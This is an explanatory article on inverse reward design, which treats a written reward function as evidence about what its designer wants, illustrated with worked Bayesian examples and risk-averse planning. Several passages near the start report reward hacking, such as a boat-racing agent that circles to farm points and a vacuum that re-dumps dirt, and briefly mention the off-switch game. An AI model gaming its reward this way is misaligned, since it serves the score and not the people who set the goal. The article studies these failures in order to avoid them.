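# Inverse reward design: inferring what a person wants from an imperfect reward or instruction

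## Why a written reward or order falls short of what its author wants

Inverse reward design is a method in artificial intelligence for inferring what a person wants a machine to do from an imperfect statement of it. That statement is usually a reward function, a rule that scores the machine's behaviour numerically so that the machine can look for the behaviour with the highest total score. Engineers ordinarily treat the reward function as the definition of the task. In inverse reward design, the machine treats it as evidence about the task and interprets it in light of the situations the person had in mind when writing it. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Smitha Milli, Pieter Abbeel, Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan introduced the method at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2017.

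*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with an engineer, Alice, who is building a mobile robot and wants it to reach a target location quickly. She expects it to meet grass lawns and dirt paths, so she trains a perception system to tell them apart and writes a reward function that favours fast progress and, where possible, dirt over grass. This works on lawns and paths, but the robot later encounters lava, which Alice never considered. The perception system has no category for lava, so it returns a meaningless label. The reward function gives that label an arbitrary score, and the robot may well drive into the lava.

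Alice is the *designer*. Her *true reward* is the reward function that would express everything she wants, including that the robot avoid lava. She knows it only implicitly. She would object to the lava at once, but she never wrote the objection down, and the robot has no access to it. The reward function she did write is the *proxy reward*. The *training environment* consists of the lawns and paths she had in mind or tested on, and the *test environment* is whatever the robot meets afterwards. More testing on lawns would not have revealed the problem, because reward functions that differ only in whether they punish lava produce the same routes on a map without lava.

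### Side effects and reward hacking

Alice's mistake was an omission. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) calls the result a *negative side effect*. The objective covers one task and gives no weight to anything else in the surroundings. The paper's example is a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over. The designer can add a penalty for knocking over vases, but the robot could do many other kinds of damage, such as shorting an electrical socket or damaging a wall, and listing them all in advance may not be feasible. The Berkeley paper cites an early case, King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold without exempting his food.

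In *reward hacking*, by contrast, the designer does include a measure of success, and it tracks the goal in the cases the designer imagines, but a machine that optimizes it hard finds a way to raise it without serving the goal. In the standard example, from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), researchers trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players score by hitting targets along the route, not by advancing round the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

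An older example is the vacuum cleaner in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence. If the designer measures performance by the amount of dirt cleaned up in an eight-hour shift, the machine does best by repeatedly cleaning up dirt and dumping it back on the floor. The chapter recommends awarding a point for each clean square at each moment instead, because a designer should measure what she wants in the world rather than how she thinks the machine should behave. This is good advice, but it helps only a designer who can say what she wants, and Alice could not have ruled out lava without first thinking of it.

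The boat race fits the division into training and test environments only if the training environment means the situations the designer had in mind, because the lagoon was there from the start. The researchers pictured boats going round the course, and among such boats score and progress rise together. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) later built a definition of reward hacking on this observation in *Correlated Proxies*. They define a proxy reward as one that correlates positively with the true reward across the situations and actions that come up under some ordinary "base" behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to less true reward than the base behaviour earned. In their traffic simulation, for instance, a few autonomous cars drive among many human ones, and the true goal is short commutes. Average speed is a reasonable proxy as long as the cars drive much as people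 do, but not when a learning algorithm maximises it. The definition also covers language models that developers train on learned rewards.

Nearly every proxy reward a designer might write can be hacked in principle. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected total can never lower the expected total of the true reward. When the machine may choose among all possible ways of behaving, including randomised ones, only two kinds of proxy meet this condition: a function that gives everything the same score, which is useless as guidance, or, as Laidlaw and colleagues put it, the true reward itself up to scaling. Whether a machine hacks any other proxy in practice depends on its situation and abilities.

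### Orders, and three papers from Berkeley

Orders fail for a simpler reason: each is a single choice on a single occasion, and people sometimes choose badly. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) gives two examples. A self-driving car should certainly give way when its owner tries to take over because the car is going too fast in the snow, but not when a child turns on the manual driving mode by accident. Both inputs call for manual control, but they differ as evidence of what anyone wants. The idea that a machine might act on intent instead of the literal instruction is decades old. Warren Teitelman's "Do What I Mean" software, from 1970, corrected programmers' errors by interpreting what they had meant to write.

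The Berkeley group studied orders before it studied written reward functions. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues began with the most drastic order, switching the robot off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (November 2016), they studied when a robot has an incentive to leave its own off switch working. They assumed that a person cannot simply write down a correct version of her utility function (the full ranking of outcomes by how much she values them). Milli and colleagues studied orders in general in May 2017, and *Inverse Reward Design* dealt with the reward function itself in November 2017. In all three papers, the robot exists to serve the person, does not know the true reward, and treats what she does as evidence about it, whether she presses a switch, gives an order or writes a reward.

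### The formal tools

A *Markov decision process* is the usual mathematical description of a task that unfolds in steps. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions available, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward function, and a horizon (the number of steps). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and a *trajectory* is one run through the process from start to finish. Solving the process means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward. For Alice's robot, the states are squares on a map and the actions are moves north, south, east and west.

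The Berkeley papers on obedience and reward design also assume that reward is a weighted sum. The *feature counts* φ(ξ) of a trajectory ξ are the amounts of each relevant thing it contains, and w is the list of weights. The reward is then w · φ(ξ), the sum of each count multiplied by its weight. Suppose Alice's proxy subtracts 1 point for each dirt square, 3 for each grass square and nothing for lava, while her true reward subtracts 100 for each lava square. The comparison below of three routes to the target omits the bonus for arriving, which is the same for all of them.

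| Route | Dirt | Grass | Lava | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round by the path | 8 | 0 | 0 | −8 | −8 |
| Across the lawn | 2 | 3 | 0 | −11 | −11 |
| Across the lava | 2 | 0 | 3 | −2 | −302 |

A *literal robot*, one that maximises the proxy reward as written, takes the lava route. The training environment contains only the path and the lawn, for which the two reward columns are identical.

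To learn from what people do, a robot also needs to assume how their choices relate to their wishes. Assuming perfect rationality is too strong, because a single mistake would then make the robot rule out the person's true reward. The standard alternative is a *noisily rational* chooser, who picks each option with probability proportional to exp(β × value), where value is measured by the true reward and β is the person's *rationality*. If one of two options is worth 1 point more than the other, the person picks the better one 73% of the time with β = 1, about 95% of the time with β = 3, and half the time with β = 0. Larger mistakes are rarer than smaller ones, so with β = 1, widening the gap from 1 point to 3 also raises the figure to about 95%. (The off-switch and obedience papers divide by a *noise level*, τ = 1/β, instead of multiplying by β. Both write this noise level as β, so a high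 β in those papers means a less reliable person.) The formula is a convenient simplification, and Milli and colleagues state that people are not truly noisily rational.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* uses this assumption to infer a reward function from someone's behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for good behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms for the inverse problem in 2000. One common method uses Bayes' rule. The robot multiplies the probability it gave each candidate reward function beforehand by the probability of the observed behaviour if that candidate were the true one, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The rescaled probabilities are called the *posterior*.

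Suppose the robot watches Alice walk to the target and considers two candidates equally likely. Either she dislikes grass, and the path is worth 1 point more to her than the lawn, or she cares only about distance, and the lawn is worth 1 point more. She takes the path. With β = 1, that choice has probability 0.73 under the first candidate and 0.27 under the second, so the robot now assigns a 73% probability to her disliking grass. If she takes the path again the next day, that probability rises to 88%. A robot that assumed she was more reliable, with β = 3, would have reached 95% after one walk. How much a robot learns from a person therefore depends heavily on how reliable it assumes the person is, and somebody has to supply that assumption.

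### Whose limits the proxy reflects

Reinforcement learning algorithms work the same way whatever the source of the reward function, so they don't explain where it comes from. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, treated its source as a problem in its own right. They began with a fitness function, which measures how well an agent's whole life has gone, and a range of environments the agent might live in. The optimal reward function, which need not resemble the fitness function, is the one that leads a given learning agent to the highest expected fitness across those environments.

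Their demonstration is a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's fitness goes up by one for every time step on which it is not hungry. Drinking adds nothing to fitness directly, but a thirsty agent cannot eat, and after it drinks, thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step. The researchers searched through 3,240 reward functions, letting agents learn under each over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best one penalised thirst, although thirst does not count towards fitness, and so did every other reward function that beat the best one based on fitness alone. The size of the penalty mattered a good deal, because an agent rewarded too much for not being thirsty kept its thirst quenched and did not eat often enough.

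An agent that could learn and plan without limit would presumably not need a reward that differs from what its designer wants. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested this with a simulated bird that hunts for worms at the ends of three corridors and can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. An extra reward for actions the bird had not tried recently made its search more systematic, and it ate many more worms. The advantage vanished when the bird could plan eight steps ahead, which is as far away as any worm could be. In this line of work, the designer knows what she wants but deliberately writes a different reward to compensate for the agent's limits.

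*Inverse Reward Design* keeps the structure but moves the limitation to the designer, so the proxy now differs from the true reward because people make mistakes. There is decent evidence that even experts make them on tiny tasks. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, asked 30 experienced practitioners to write reward functions for a version of the same food-and-water grid, and 53% wrote one whose best policy departed significantly from what they intended. The experts tended to score each situation by how good it looked on its own, whereas the learning algorithm adds rewards up over time. If a designer gives at least as much reward for being hungry but not thirsty as for having eaten, the best policy is to stand at the water and keep drinking.

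Booth and colleagues argue that their results support treating reward functions as observations and not as true specifications. They are surely right in general, but their experts went wrong in the very grid they were designing for, while Alice's reward function worked on the lawns and failed only on the lava. The Berkeley formulation is about designers like Alice. It assumes that she comes close to solving a *reward design problem* with four parts: the true reward, a model of the training environment, a set of proxy rewards she could write, and a model of how the robot will behave under each proxy. She picks a proxy that leads to behaviour with high true reward in the training environment, but the robot may end up in a different one. In the inverse problem, the robot must infer the true reward from her chosen proxy, the model of the training environment and the model of its own behaviour.

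## Reading a reward function as evidence

Formally, an inverse reward design problem consists of the chosen proxy, the model of the training environment, the model of the robot's behaviour, the set of candidates for the true reward, and the set of proxies the designer could have written. A proxy rarely identifies a single true reward, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use Bayes' rule, starting from a *prior*, the probability the robot assigns to each candidate before considering the proxy.

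Inverse reward design links the proxy to the true reward by adding to this definition one assumption about the designer, that she is more likely to choose a proxy if it leads to behaviour with higher true reward in the training environment. The numbers in the proxy need not resemble those in the true reward. Alice's proxy ignored lava, but it was still as good a choice as any for a map without lava.

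### The argument and what it excludes

The case for reading a proxy this way has five premises.

1. The designer has a true reward, and it is one of the robot's candidates.
2. She judged proxies by the behaviour they would produce in the training environment, and by nothing else.
3. She could predict that behaviour.
4. She made mistakes at random, and costly ones less often than cheap ones.
5. The robot knows what the training environment was and which proxies she could have written.

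If all five hold, the proxy is evidence about the true reward only to the extent that the true reward affects the value of behaviour in the training environment. The proxy doesn't change what the robot believes about anything else.

A robot can't infer a true reward that it can't represent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that perceives terrain only as red, green and blue values. No weighted sum of those three values is likely to capture both a mild dislike of grass and a strong aversion to lava, so the robot would spread its confidence over candidate rewards that are all wrong. The candidates can be more complex than the proxies, though. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) restricts the proxies to weighted sums but lets the true reward be any function for which Bayesian inference is feasible.

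A drawback of judging proxies only by behaviour is that it excludes a designer who uses the numbers themselves to say what she cares about. Suppose Alice had thought of lava and written −100 for it, although her test map had none. The number would not affect the robot's route on that map, so the model would treat it as no more informative than any other number, and the robot would ignore her warning. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, interviewed by Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP (2021), said that a designer who notices such a gap does best to add the missing element to the training environment. The −100 would then count, because it would change what the robot does there.

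The interview also distinguishes two meanings of "training environment". In the literal one, a company that makes household robots fills a warehouse with mock living rooms, and its engineers revise the reward function until the robot behaves well in all of them. The company then has a record of the environment. In the other, the environment exists only in the designer's head, and the robot has to estimate it, much as an employee has to work out what circumstances the boss was imagining. Hadfield-Menell said that in both cases the model leaves out how developers choose test situations. They tend to pick ones that bring out what matters to them, and a robot that takes the environment as given learns nothing from that choice.

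This model of the designer is distinctive because the proxy depends on the training environment. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a theoretical paper on agents that optimise proxies, assumes that once the true reward is fixed, the proxy is statistically independent of the environment. In inverse reward design, that assumption can hold for a test environment that the designer never foresaw, but not for the training environment. If the proxy were independent of the training environment, knowing where she had tested it would not help the robot interpret it.

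The premises about prediction and mistakes concern the designer's competence. Many of the experts Booth and colleagues studied would not meet the prediction premise. The premise that mistakes are random excludes systematic errors, such as habitually rewarding progress too generously. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their error model is simple.

Some recent work avoids modelling the designer. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes a method that trains a policy against a set of plausible proxies, defined as all those that correlate closely enough with the true reward. In place of a model of the designer, the method needs an assumption about how good the proxy is. It makes no use of the fact that Alice tested lawns but not lava.

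### Demonstrations and words

In inverse reinforcement learning, the person shows the robot the behaviour, whereas in inverse reward design she writes a proxy reward function, and the robot must first work out what behaviour that function leads to in the training environment. A robot that skipped this step and treated the proxy as a slightly inaccurate copy of the true reward would conclude that Alice is almost indifferent to lava.

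One reason to ask for a reward function, even if the robot will treat it only as evidence, is that people can't always demonstrate what they want. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, point out that in complex situations a supervisor may recognise the right behaviour without being able to perform it. For example, no person can directly steer the motors of a robot arm with seven degrees of freedom.

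*The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell's doctoral dissertation (2021), adds a more technical reason. Suppose a robot has three possible actions, with feature counts (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). No set of weights makes the middle action better than both of the others. A robot that infers weights from a person's choice and then maximises the resulting reward therefore never has a reason to prefer the middle action, even just after she has asked for it. A proxy avoids this difficulty because the behaviour it picks out is always the best under its own weights.

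Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the designer to a speaker. *Pragmatics* is the study of how people interpret words in context, especially in light of what else the speaker could have said. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all of them are. The sentence doesn't strictly imply this, but a speaker who meant "all" would have said "all". According to *Expectations over Unspoken Alternatives Predict Pragmatic Inferences* (2023), the listener has to determine the suitable alternatives and then rule out their meanings.

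The Rational Speech Act framework is a mathematical model of this reasoning. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) describes it in three layers. A literal listener takes words at face value, a speaker chooses words for their effect on the literal listener, and a pragmatic listener reasons backwards from the words to what the speaker probably meant. Its example has three objects, a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and the speaker may use one of four words: "blue", "green", "square" or "circle".

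If she says "blue", the literal listener has no reason to prefer either blue object. But a speaker who meant the blue circle could have said "circle", which fits nothing else, while one who meant the blue square had only ambiguous words to choose from. If she chooses each word in proportion to the chance that it leads the literal listener to the right object, she says "blue" half the time when she means the blue square and a third of the time when she means the blue circle. A pragmatic listener who thought the two equally likely beforehand now gives the blue square a probability of 60%.

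In inverse reward design, the proxy corresponds to the word and the true reward to its meaning. The literal listener is a robot that takes the proxy literally in the training environment, and the pragmatic listener is a robot that infers which true reward would have led the designer to choose that proxy. *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) applies the comparison in the other direction, modeling ordinary speech as an attempt at reward design.

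A listener who infers what a speaker meant is harder to predict than one who takes her literally. Filan raised this in the AXRP interview by comparing Emacs, a text editor that does exactly what he types, with Google, which guesses what he wants. Predictability seems desirable in a powerful machine, but Hadfield-Menell replied that in complex settings the literal system is often just "predictably bad". His reply is convincing when a literal robot would go into lava, but less so on the lawns and paths where Alice has already checked the literal robot's behaviour, although a robot that infers her intent should mostly do the same thing there.

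### The designer model and the posterior

The *designer model* puts a number on how likely each proxy is. It is the noisily rational chooser again, except that the options are now reward functions and the value of each option is the true reward of the behaviour it produces. Write v for the weights of a proxy, w for the weights of a candidate true reward and M for the training environment. If w is the true reward, then

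P(v | w, M) ∝ exp(β × E[w · φ(ξ)])

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and E is the average over the trajectories ξ that a robot planning with v would take in M. The rationality β now describes her skill as a designer.

The average depends on how she expects the robot to plan. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume she expects it to take each trajectory with probability proportional to exp(v · φ(ξ)), which makes the robot noisily rational too, but with respect to the proxy. This is the *maximum-entropy* distribution, a standard choice in inverse reinforcement learning. In a published review of the paper for NIPS 2017, an anonymous reviewer asked whether the method could work without it. Ratner and colleagues later did without it by using a robot that always takes the best trajectory under its proxy, which is also easier to work through by hand.

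Because reward is a weighted sum, all that matters about a proxy is the average feature counts of the behaviour it leads to. Call these φ_v. The expected true reward is then w · φ_v, and Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

P(w | v, M) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w · φ_v) / Z(w)

Z(w) = the sum of exp(β w · φ_u) over every proxy u that the designer could have written

If the weights can take any value in a range, the sum becomes an integral. The constant Z(w) makes the probabilities of all the available proxies add up to one, given that w is the true reward. It is easy to confuse with the constant at the end of any Bayesian calculation, which makes the probabilities of all the candidate true rewards add up to one. One of the NIPS reviewers confused them and objected that the paper integrated over the wrong variable, which the authors then clarified. Z(w) has to be in the formula from the start because it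 differs from one candidate to the next, whereas the final constant is the same for every candidate, so a robot can leave it until last.

### A worked example with three candidates

Suppose the robot considers three candidates, written as weights for dirt, grass and lava: (−1, −4, −1), (−1, −4, −5) and (−1, −1, −1). It gives each a prior probability of one third. The training environment has two routes. Route A crosses 6 dirt squares, and route B crosses 2 dirt squares and 2 grass squares. The designer can choose between two proxies, one that sends the robot along A and one that sends it along B. She chooses the first, and the robot assumes β = 0.5.

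If the true weights are (−1, −4, −1), route A is worth −6 and route B is worth −10. The probability that she picks the proxy for A is

exp(0.5 × −6) / [exp(0.5 × −6) + exp(0.5 × −10)] = 0.0498 / (0.0498 + 0.0067) = 0.881

The same calculation for the other candidates, followed by Bayes' rule, gives these figures.

| Candidate (dirt, grass, lava) | Value of A | Value of B | Probability of her choice | Posterior |
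|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −4, −1) | −6 | −10 | 0.881 | 0.434 |
| (−1, −4, −5) | −6 | −10 | 0.881 | 0.434 |
| (−1, −1, −1) | −6 | −4 | 0.269 | 0.132 |

Her choice gives the robot evidence about grass but not about lava. The third candidate, which penalizes grass no more than dirt, has fallen from 33% to 13%, because a designer with those wishes would probably have sent the robot along the shorter route. The first two candidates, which differ only in their weight for lava, are still equally likely. They would remain so however reliable the robot assumed her to be. With β = 2, for example, the third candidate would fall below 1%, but the first two would still be equally likely.

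Those even odds come from the prior. If the robot had started out thinking the harsher lava weight was three times as likely as the mild one, it would still think so afterwards. The prior can also link lava to grass. In the example, the total probability of a 5-point lava penalty rises from 0.333 to 0.434, although the designer's choice contained no information about lava. It rises because the candidate that became less likely happened to combine mild weights for both grass and lava. A NIPS reviewer asked what to do about the prior in general, and rightly suspected that there is no universal answer.

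Only the constant Z(w) distinguishes the three candidates here. Route A is worth −6 under each of them, so exp(β w · φ_v) is 0.0498 in all three rows, and a robot that left out Z(w) would learn nothing. It would also wrongly favor a fourth candidate that gave every terrain 0 points, because exp(0) = 1, about 20 times the figure for the others. With Z(w) included, the fourth candidate's figure is 0.5, between the others, because a designer with no preferences chooses each proxy half the time.

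Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say informally that the robot should treat two reward functions as equally likely if they would produce similar behaviour in the training environment, but their formula is stricter. Weights of (−1, −10, −1) also favour route A, but by 16 points instead of 4. A designer with those weights would almost never choose the wrong proxy, so the probability of her choice rises from 0.881 to more than 0.999, and the robot slightly favours the stronger dislike of grass. Two candidates tie exactly only if they agree on the differences in value between all the behaviours that the available proxies could produce, as the two lava candidates do.

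The result also depends on which proxies she could have written. If we add a third proxy that leads to route A, the probability of the proxy she chose becomes 0.468 under the first two candidates and 0.212 under the last. The posterior probabilities of the three candidates are then 0.408, 0.408 and 0.185. Her choice is now weaker evidence about grass, because more of the proxies available to her would have led to A. The same difficulty arises in the study of language. *Expectations over Unspoken Alternatives Predict Pragmatic Inferences* leaves open how a Rational Speech Act model should represent a listener who is unsure what the alternatives were.

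### Why the constant is expensive

In the example, Z(w) has two terms. If a designer can set each of three weights to any of 20 values, Z(w) has 8,000 terms, and with ten weights it has about ten trillion. Each term requires the feature counts φ_u of a different proxy. To find them, the robot has to solve a planning problem to work out how it would have behaved in the training environment with that proxy as its reward function.

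Statisticians call a problem of this kind *doubly intractable*. They usually handle a difficult posterior with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that sample candidates in proportion to their probability. These methods need only the ratio between two candidates' probabilities, so the normalizing constant in Bayes' rule cancels. But *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions* (2023) explains, for robot arms that learn from human input, that the constant inside the model of the human does not cancel.

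The behaviour that a proxy leads to doesn't depend on the true reward, so the robot can plan once for each proxy, store the result and reuse it for every candidate. Mindermann and colleagues do this, but they still had to cut the space of candidates and proxies to 10,000 reward functions to run the exact calculation for comparison with their own method. They also observe that many reward functions lead to the same best policy. This is a well-known problem in inverse reinforcement learning, but here it helps, because the robot can discard a large share of the proxies and still have most of the possible behaviours.

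### Sampling the alternatives

The first of the two approximations that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose replaces the full set of proxies with a random sample of N of them. If φ_i stands for the feature counts that result from optimising the i-th sampled proxy, the approximate constant is

Ẑ(w) = exp(β w · φ_w) + the sum of exp(β w · φ_i) over the N sampled proxies

The extra term at the front uses φ_w, the feature counts the robot would get if it optimised the candidate w itself. The researchers included it because it helped in practice. Hadfield-Menell later suggested that it helps because the largest exponential in a sum is often a fair approximation to the whole sum, and the behaviour that optimises w gives the highest achievable value of w · φ.

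Suppose that, in the worked example, the random sample contained only the proxy for route A. Without the extra term, the designer would seem to have had no alternative, so every candidate would score 1 and the robot would learn nothing. With the extra term, the calculation for the third candidate includes route B, which that candidate rewards more highly. The scores become 0.5, 0.5 and 0.269, and the posterior is 0.394, 0.394 and 0.212. The robot correctly lowers the probability of the third candidate, though by less than it would with the exact calculation.

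The robot solves the planning problems for the sampled proxies once. The extra term requires solving one more planning problem for each candidate, which is feasible where ordinary inverse reinforcement learning is feasible. Ratner and colleagues leave the term out and average over proxies whose weights they draw at random between 0 and 1. Other researchers have instead replaced the whole constant with the reward of the best trajectory, according to *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*.

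Ratner and colleagues also consider a proxy that the designer tested in several training environments. They multiply the probabilities of her choosing it in each environment, as if she had made a separate choice each time and happened to pick the same proxy.

### Imagined demonstrations

The other approximation stops comparing proxies and compares trajectories. It borrows its constant from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, in which the probability of a demonstrated trajectory ξ, if the true weights are w, is exp(w · φ(ξ)) divided by the sum of the same expression over all possible trajectories. Call that sum S(w). The approximate posterior is

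P(w | v, M) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w · φ_v) / S(w)^β

The exponent β can be read as a number of demonstrations. If a person gave the robot n independent demonstrations with average feature counts φ_v, the robot would multiply their probabilities to get exp(n w · φ_v) / S(w)^n, which is the same formula with n in place of β. So the robot can work out how it would behave under the proxy in the training environment, treat that behaviour as if the designer had demonstrated it β times, and run ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The more skilled the robot assumes she is at reward design, the more demonstrations it counts. One of the NIPS reviewers called this reading "a pleasant surprise". It also shows that the robot needs the proxy only to compute φ_v and can then discard it.

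In the worked example β is 0.5, so the robot imagines half a demonstration of route A. The formula still works with a fractional demonstration. The only trajectories are A and B. The first two candidates each score 0.991 and the third scores 0.345, which gives a posterior of 0.426, 0.426 and 0.148, close to the exact 0.434, 0.434 and 0.132.

The agreement is partly luck. S(w) covers everything the robot could do in the training environment, including aimless wandering that no sensible proxy would lead to, whereas Z(w) covers only the behaviour that the available proxies would produce. When these two sets of behaviour differ greatly, the two posteriors can too. With S(w), the robot no longer has to solve a planning problem for each alternative proxy, although it still has to evaluate S(w) for each candidate.

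### Why a constant shift makes no difference

The zero point of a feature is usually arbitrary. An engineer could count grass squares from 0 or from 10, and the robot's conclusions shouldn't depend on that choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that adding the same vector c to the feature counts of every trajectory in the training environment doesn't change the posterior, whether it is computed with the exact constant Z(w) or the borrowed one.

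The shift does not change the robot's behaviour under any proxy. It multiplies exp(v · φ(ξ)) by the same factor, exp(v · c), for every trajectory, and this factor cancels when the robot turns these numbers into probabilities. (A robot that always takes the best trajectory also behaves the same, since every trajectory's reward changes by v · c.) The average feature counts therefore change from φ_v to φ_v + c for the proxy v, and from φ_u to φ_u + c for every other proxy u.

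The numerator of the posterior is now

exp(β w · (φ_v + c)) = exp(β w · c) × exp(β w · φ_v)

Every term in Z(w) gains the same factor, exp(β w · c), which comes out of the sum and cancels with the factor in the numerator. With the borrowed constant, S(w) gains a factor of exp(w · c). Raising S(w) to the power β turns this into exp(β w · c), which also cancels. The prior doesn't depend on the training environment's features, so the posterior is unchanged.

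The theorem concerns the totals for whole trajectories. A constant added to every *square* adds the same amount to every total only if all trajectories have the same number of steps, as in the fixed-horizon processes that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider. In the worked example, route A has six squares and route B has four, so an extra point of dirt per square would change the comparison between them.

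The same reasoning identifies the correct first term of the sampling formula, which is misprinted in some texts of the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. The correct term is exp(β w · φ_w), as in the web version of the preprint and Hadfield-Menell's dissertation. The conference text omits β, giving exp(w · φ_w), and one text of the preprint also omits the exponential, giving w · φ_w. With the correct term, a shift multiplies every term of Ẑ(w) by exp(β w · c), and the factor cancels. Without β in the first term, the factor cancels for all shifts only if β is 1. The version without the exponential is wrong even before any shift. For the first candidate in the example, its first term would be −6 and the rest of the sum about 0.06, so the constant and the probability of the designer's choice would both be negative.

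A robot therefore learns from a proxy only how much better some behaviour is than other behaviour in the training environment, not how good any of it is in absolute terms. Two candidate reward functions that differ only by a constant across all trajectories in that environment fit the evidence equally well. As Hadfield-Menell explained on AXRP, this becomes a practical problem for a robot that plans for the worst case, because it has to compare reward levels across candidates.

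## Acting cautiously in situations the designer did not foresee

A posterior records how unsure the robot is about the true reward, but whether the robot acts cautiously depends on how it plans. In the worked example, the designer's choice of proxy left two lava weights, −1 and −5, equally likely. Suppose the robot meets lava on a new map with two routes to the target. Route C crosses 1 dirt square and 2 lava squares, while Route D crosses 8 dirt squares.

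| Candidate (dirt, grass, lava) | Posterior | Route C | Route D |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −4, −1) | 0.434 | −3 | −8 |
| (−1, −4, −5) | 0.434 | −11 | −8 |
| (−1, −1, −1) | 0.132 | −3 | −8 |
| Expected reward | | −6.5 | −8 |
| Worst case | | −11 | −8 |

A robot that maximises expected reward crosses the lava, because −6.5 is better than −8, while one that judges each route by its worst case goes round it. The second robot is using *risk-averse planning*, which means choosing actions that do well even under unfavourable true rewards that the posterior allows. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combined this kind of planning with their inference.

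### Why averaging is not enough

Because reward is a weighted sum, averaging a route's scores under the three candidates gives the same result as scoring the route once with the average weights. Here those weights are −1 for dirt, −3.6 for grass and −2.7 for lava. A robot that plans for the average therefore acts as if it were certain of these weights, and ignores the uncertainty that the inference produced.

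The average planner is still a little better than a literal robot. The proxy might give lava no penalty at all, but the average planner penalizes each lava square almost as much as three dirt squares, so it would cross up to 5 dirt squares to avoid two lava squares. However, that penalty comes entirely from the prior. On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell said that for all the robot knows, the red squares might be a magic carpet that carries it straight to its target.

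The same thing happens when a robot learns from a demonstration instead of a proxy. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) built a small grid in which the robot knew the reward of every square except one on a shortcut to the goal. Its prior for that square had a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10, and the one demonstration it saw was consistent with taking or avoiding the shortcut. When the robot planned for the average, it valued the shortcut at 8.0 and the detour at 5.2, so it took the shortcut. When it planned for the average minus two standard deviations, the shortcut's value fell to 2.7 and the robot took the detour.

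Averaging can produce caution if the prior includes the possibility of a catastrophe. In the worked example, the planner that averages goes round the lava only if the harsh lava weight has a probability above 62.5%. If the harsh weight were −100 instead of −5, route C would be worth −201 under that candidate, and a probability of just over 2.5% would be enough. The lack of caution is therefore partly due to the prior, as Hadfield-Menell conceded in the interview. He said that he and his co-authors had used a bell-shaped prior out of laziness and that a better one would allow for extreme failures. The prior would also have to be skewed towards disasters because, as Daniel Filan pointed out, equally extreme good outcomes would cancel them out.

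Hadfield-Menell defends risk aversion because it lets an engineer account for possible catastrophes without specifying exactly how likely each one is. This seems right, and it also answers the objection that a rational agent should simply maximise expected reward. Someone who believes that unforeseen things are more often disastrous than wonderful, but can't put numbers on that belief, can reasonably use a cautious planning rule instead, and the belief then becomes an unstated assumption of the rule.

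### Two ways to plan for the worst

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a set of candidate weights from the posterior and plan for the worst candidate in the set. They consider two versions of this. The *whole-route rule* finds the worst candidate for each route and chooses the route that does best under its own worst candidate:

choose ξ to maximise min_w [w · φ(ξ)]

The *per-step rule* finds the worst candidate separately at every step and adds up the results:

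choose ξ to maximise the sum over t of min_w [w · φ(s_t)]

Here s_t is the state at step t and φ(s_t) is its features. In the worked example the two rules agree, because no other candidate gives any terrain a lower weight than (−1, −4, −5) does. They can disagree when a map contains two new terrains. Suppose one candidate in the sample has weights of −5 for lava and −1 for ice, and another has −1 for lava and −5 for ice. A route with one square of each scores −6 under both candidates, so its score under the whole-route rule is −6. The per-step rule uses the lowest-scoring candidate for each square, which gives −5 for the lava and −5 for the ice, a total of −10. If the alternative is 8 squares of dirt, the whole-route robot crosses the lava and ice, while the per-step robot goes around them.

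Although neither candidate heavily penalizes both terrains, the sample may have missed one that does, so the per-step rule may be less pessimistic than it looks. Suppose each sampled candidate has a 10% chance of heavily penalizing lava and, independently, a 10% chance of heavily penalizing ice. In a sample of 20, there is a 77% chance that at least one candidate heavily penalizes lava and at least one heavily penalizes ice, but only an 18% chance that any single candidate heavily penalizes both. The whole-route rule needs such a candidate to account for the full danger, whereas the per-step rule can combine penalties from different candidates.

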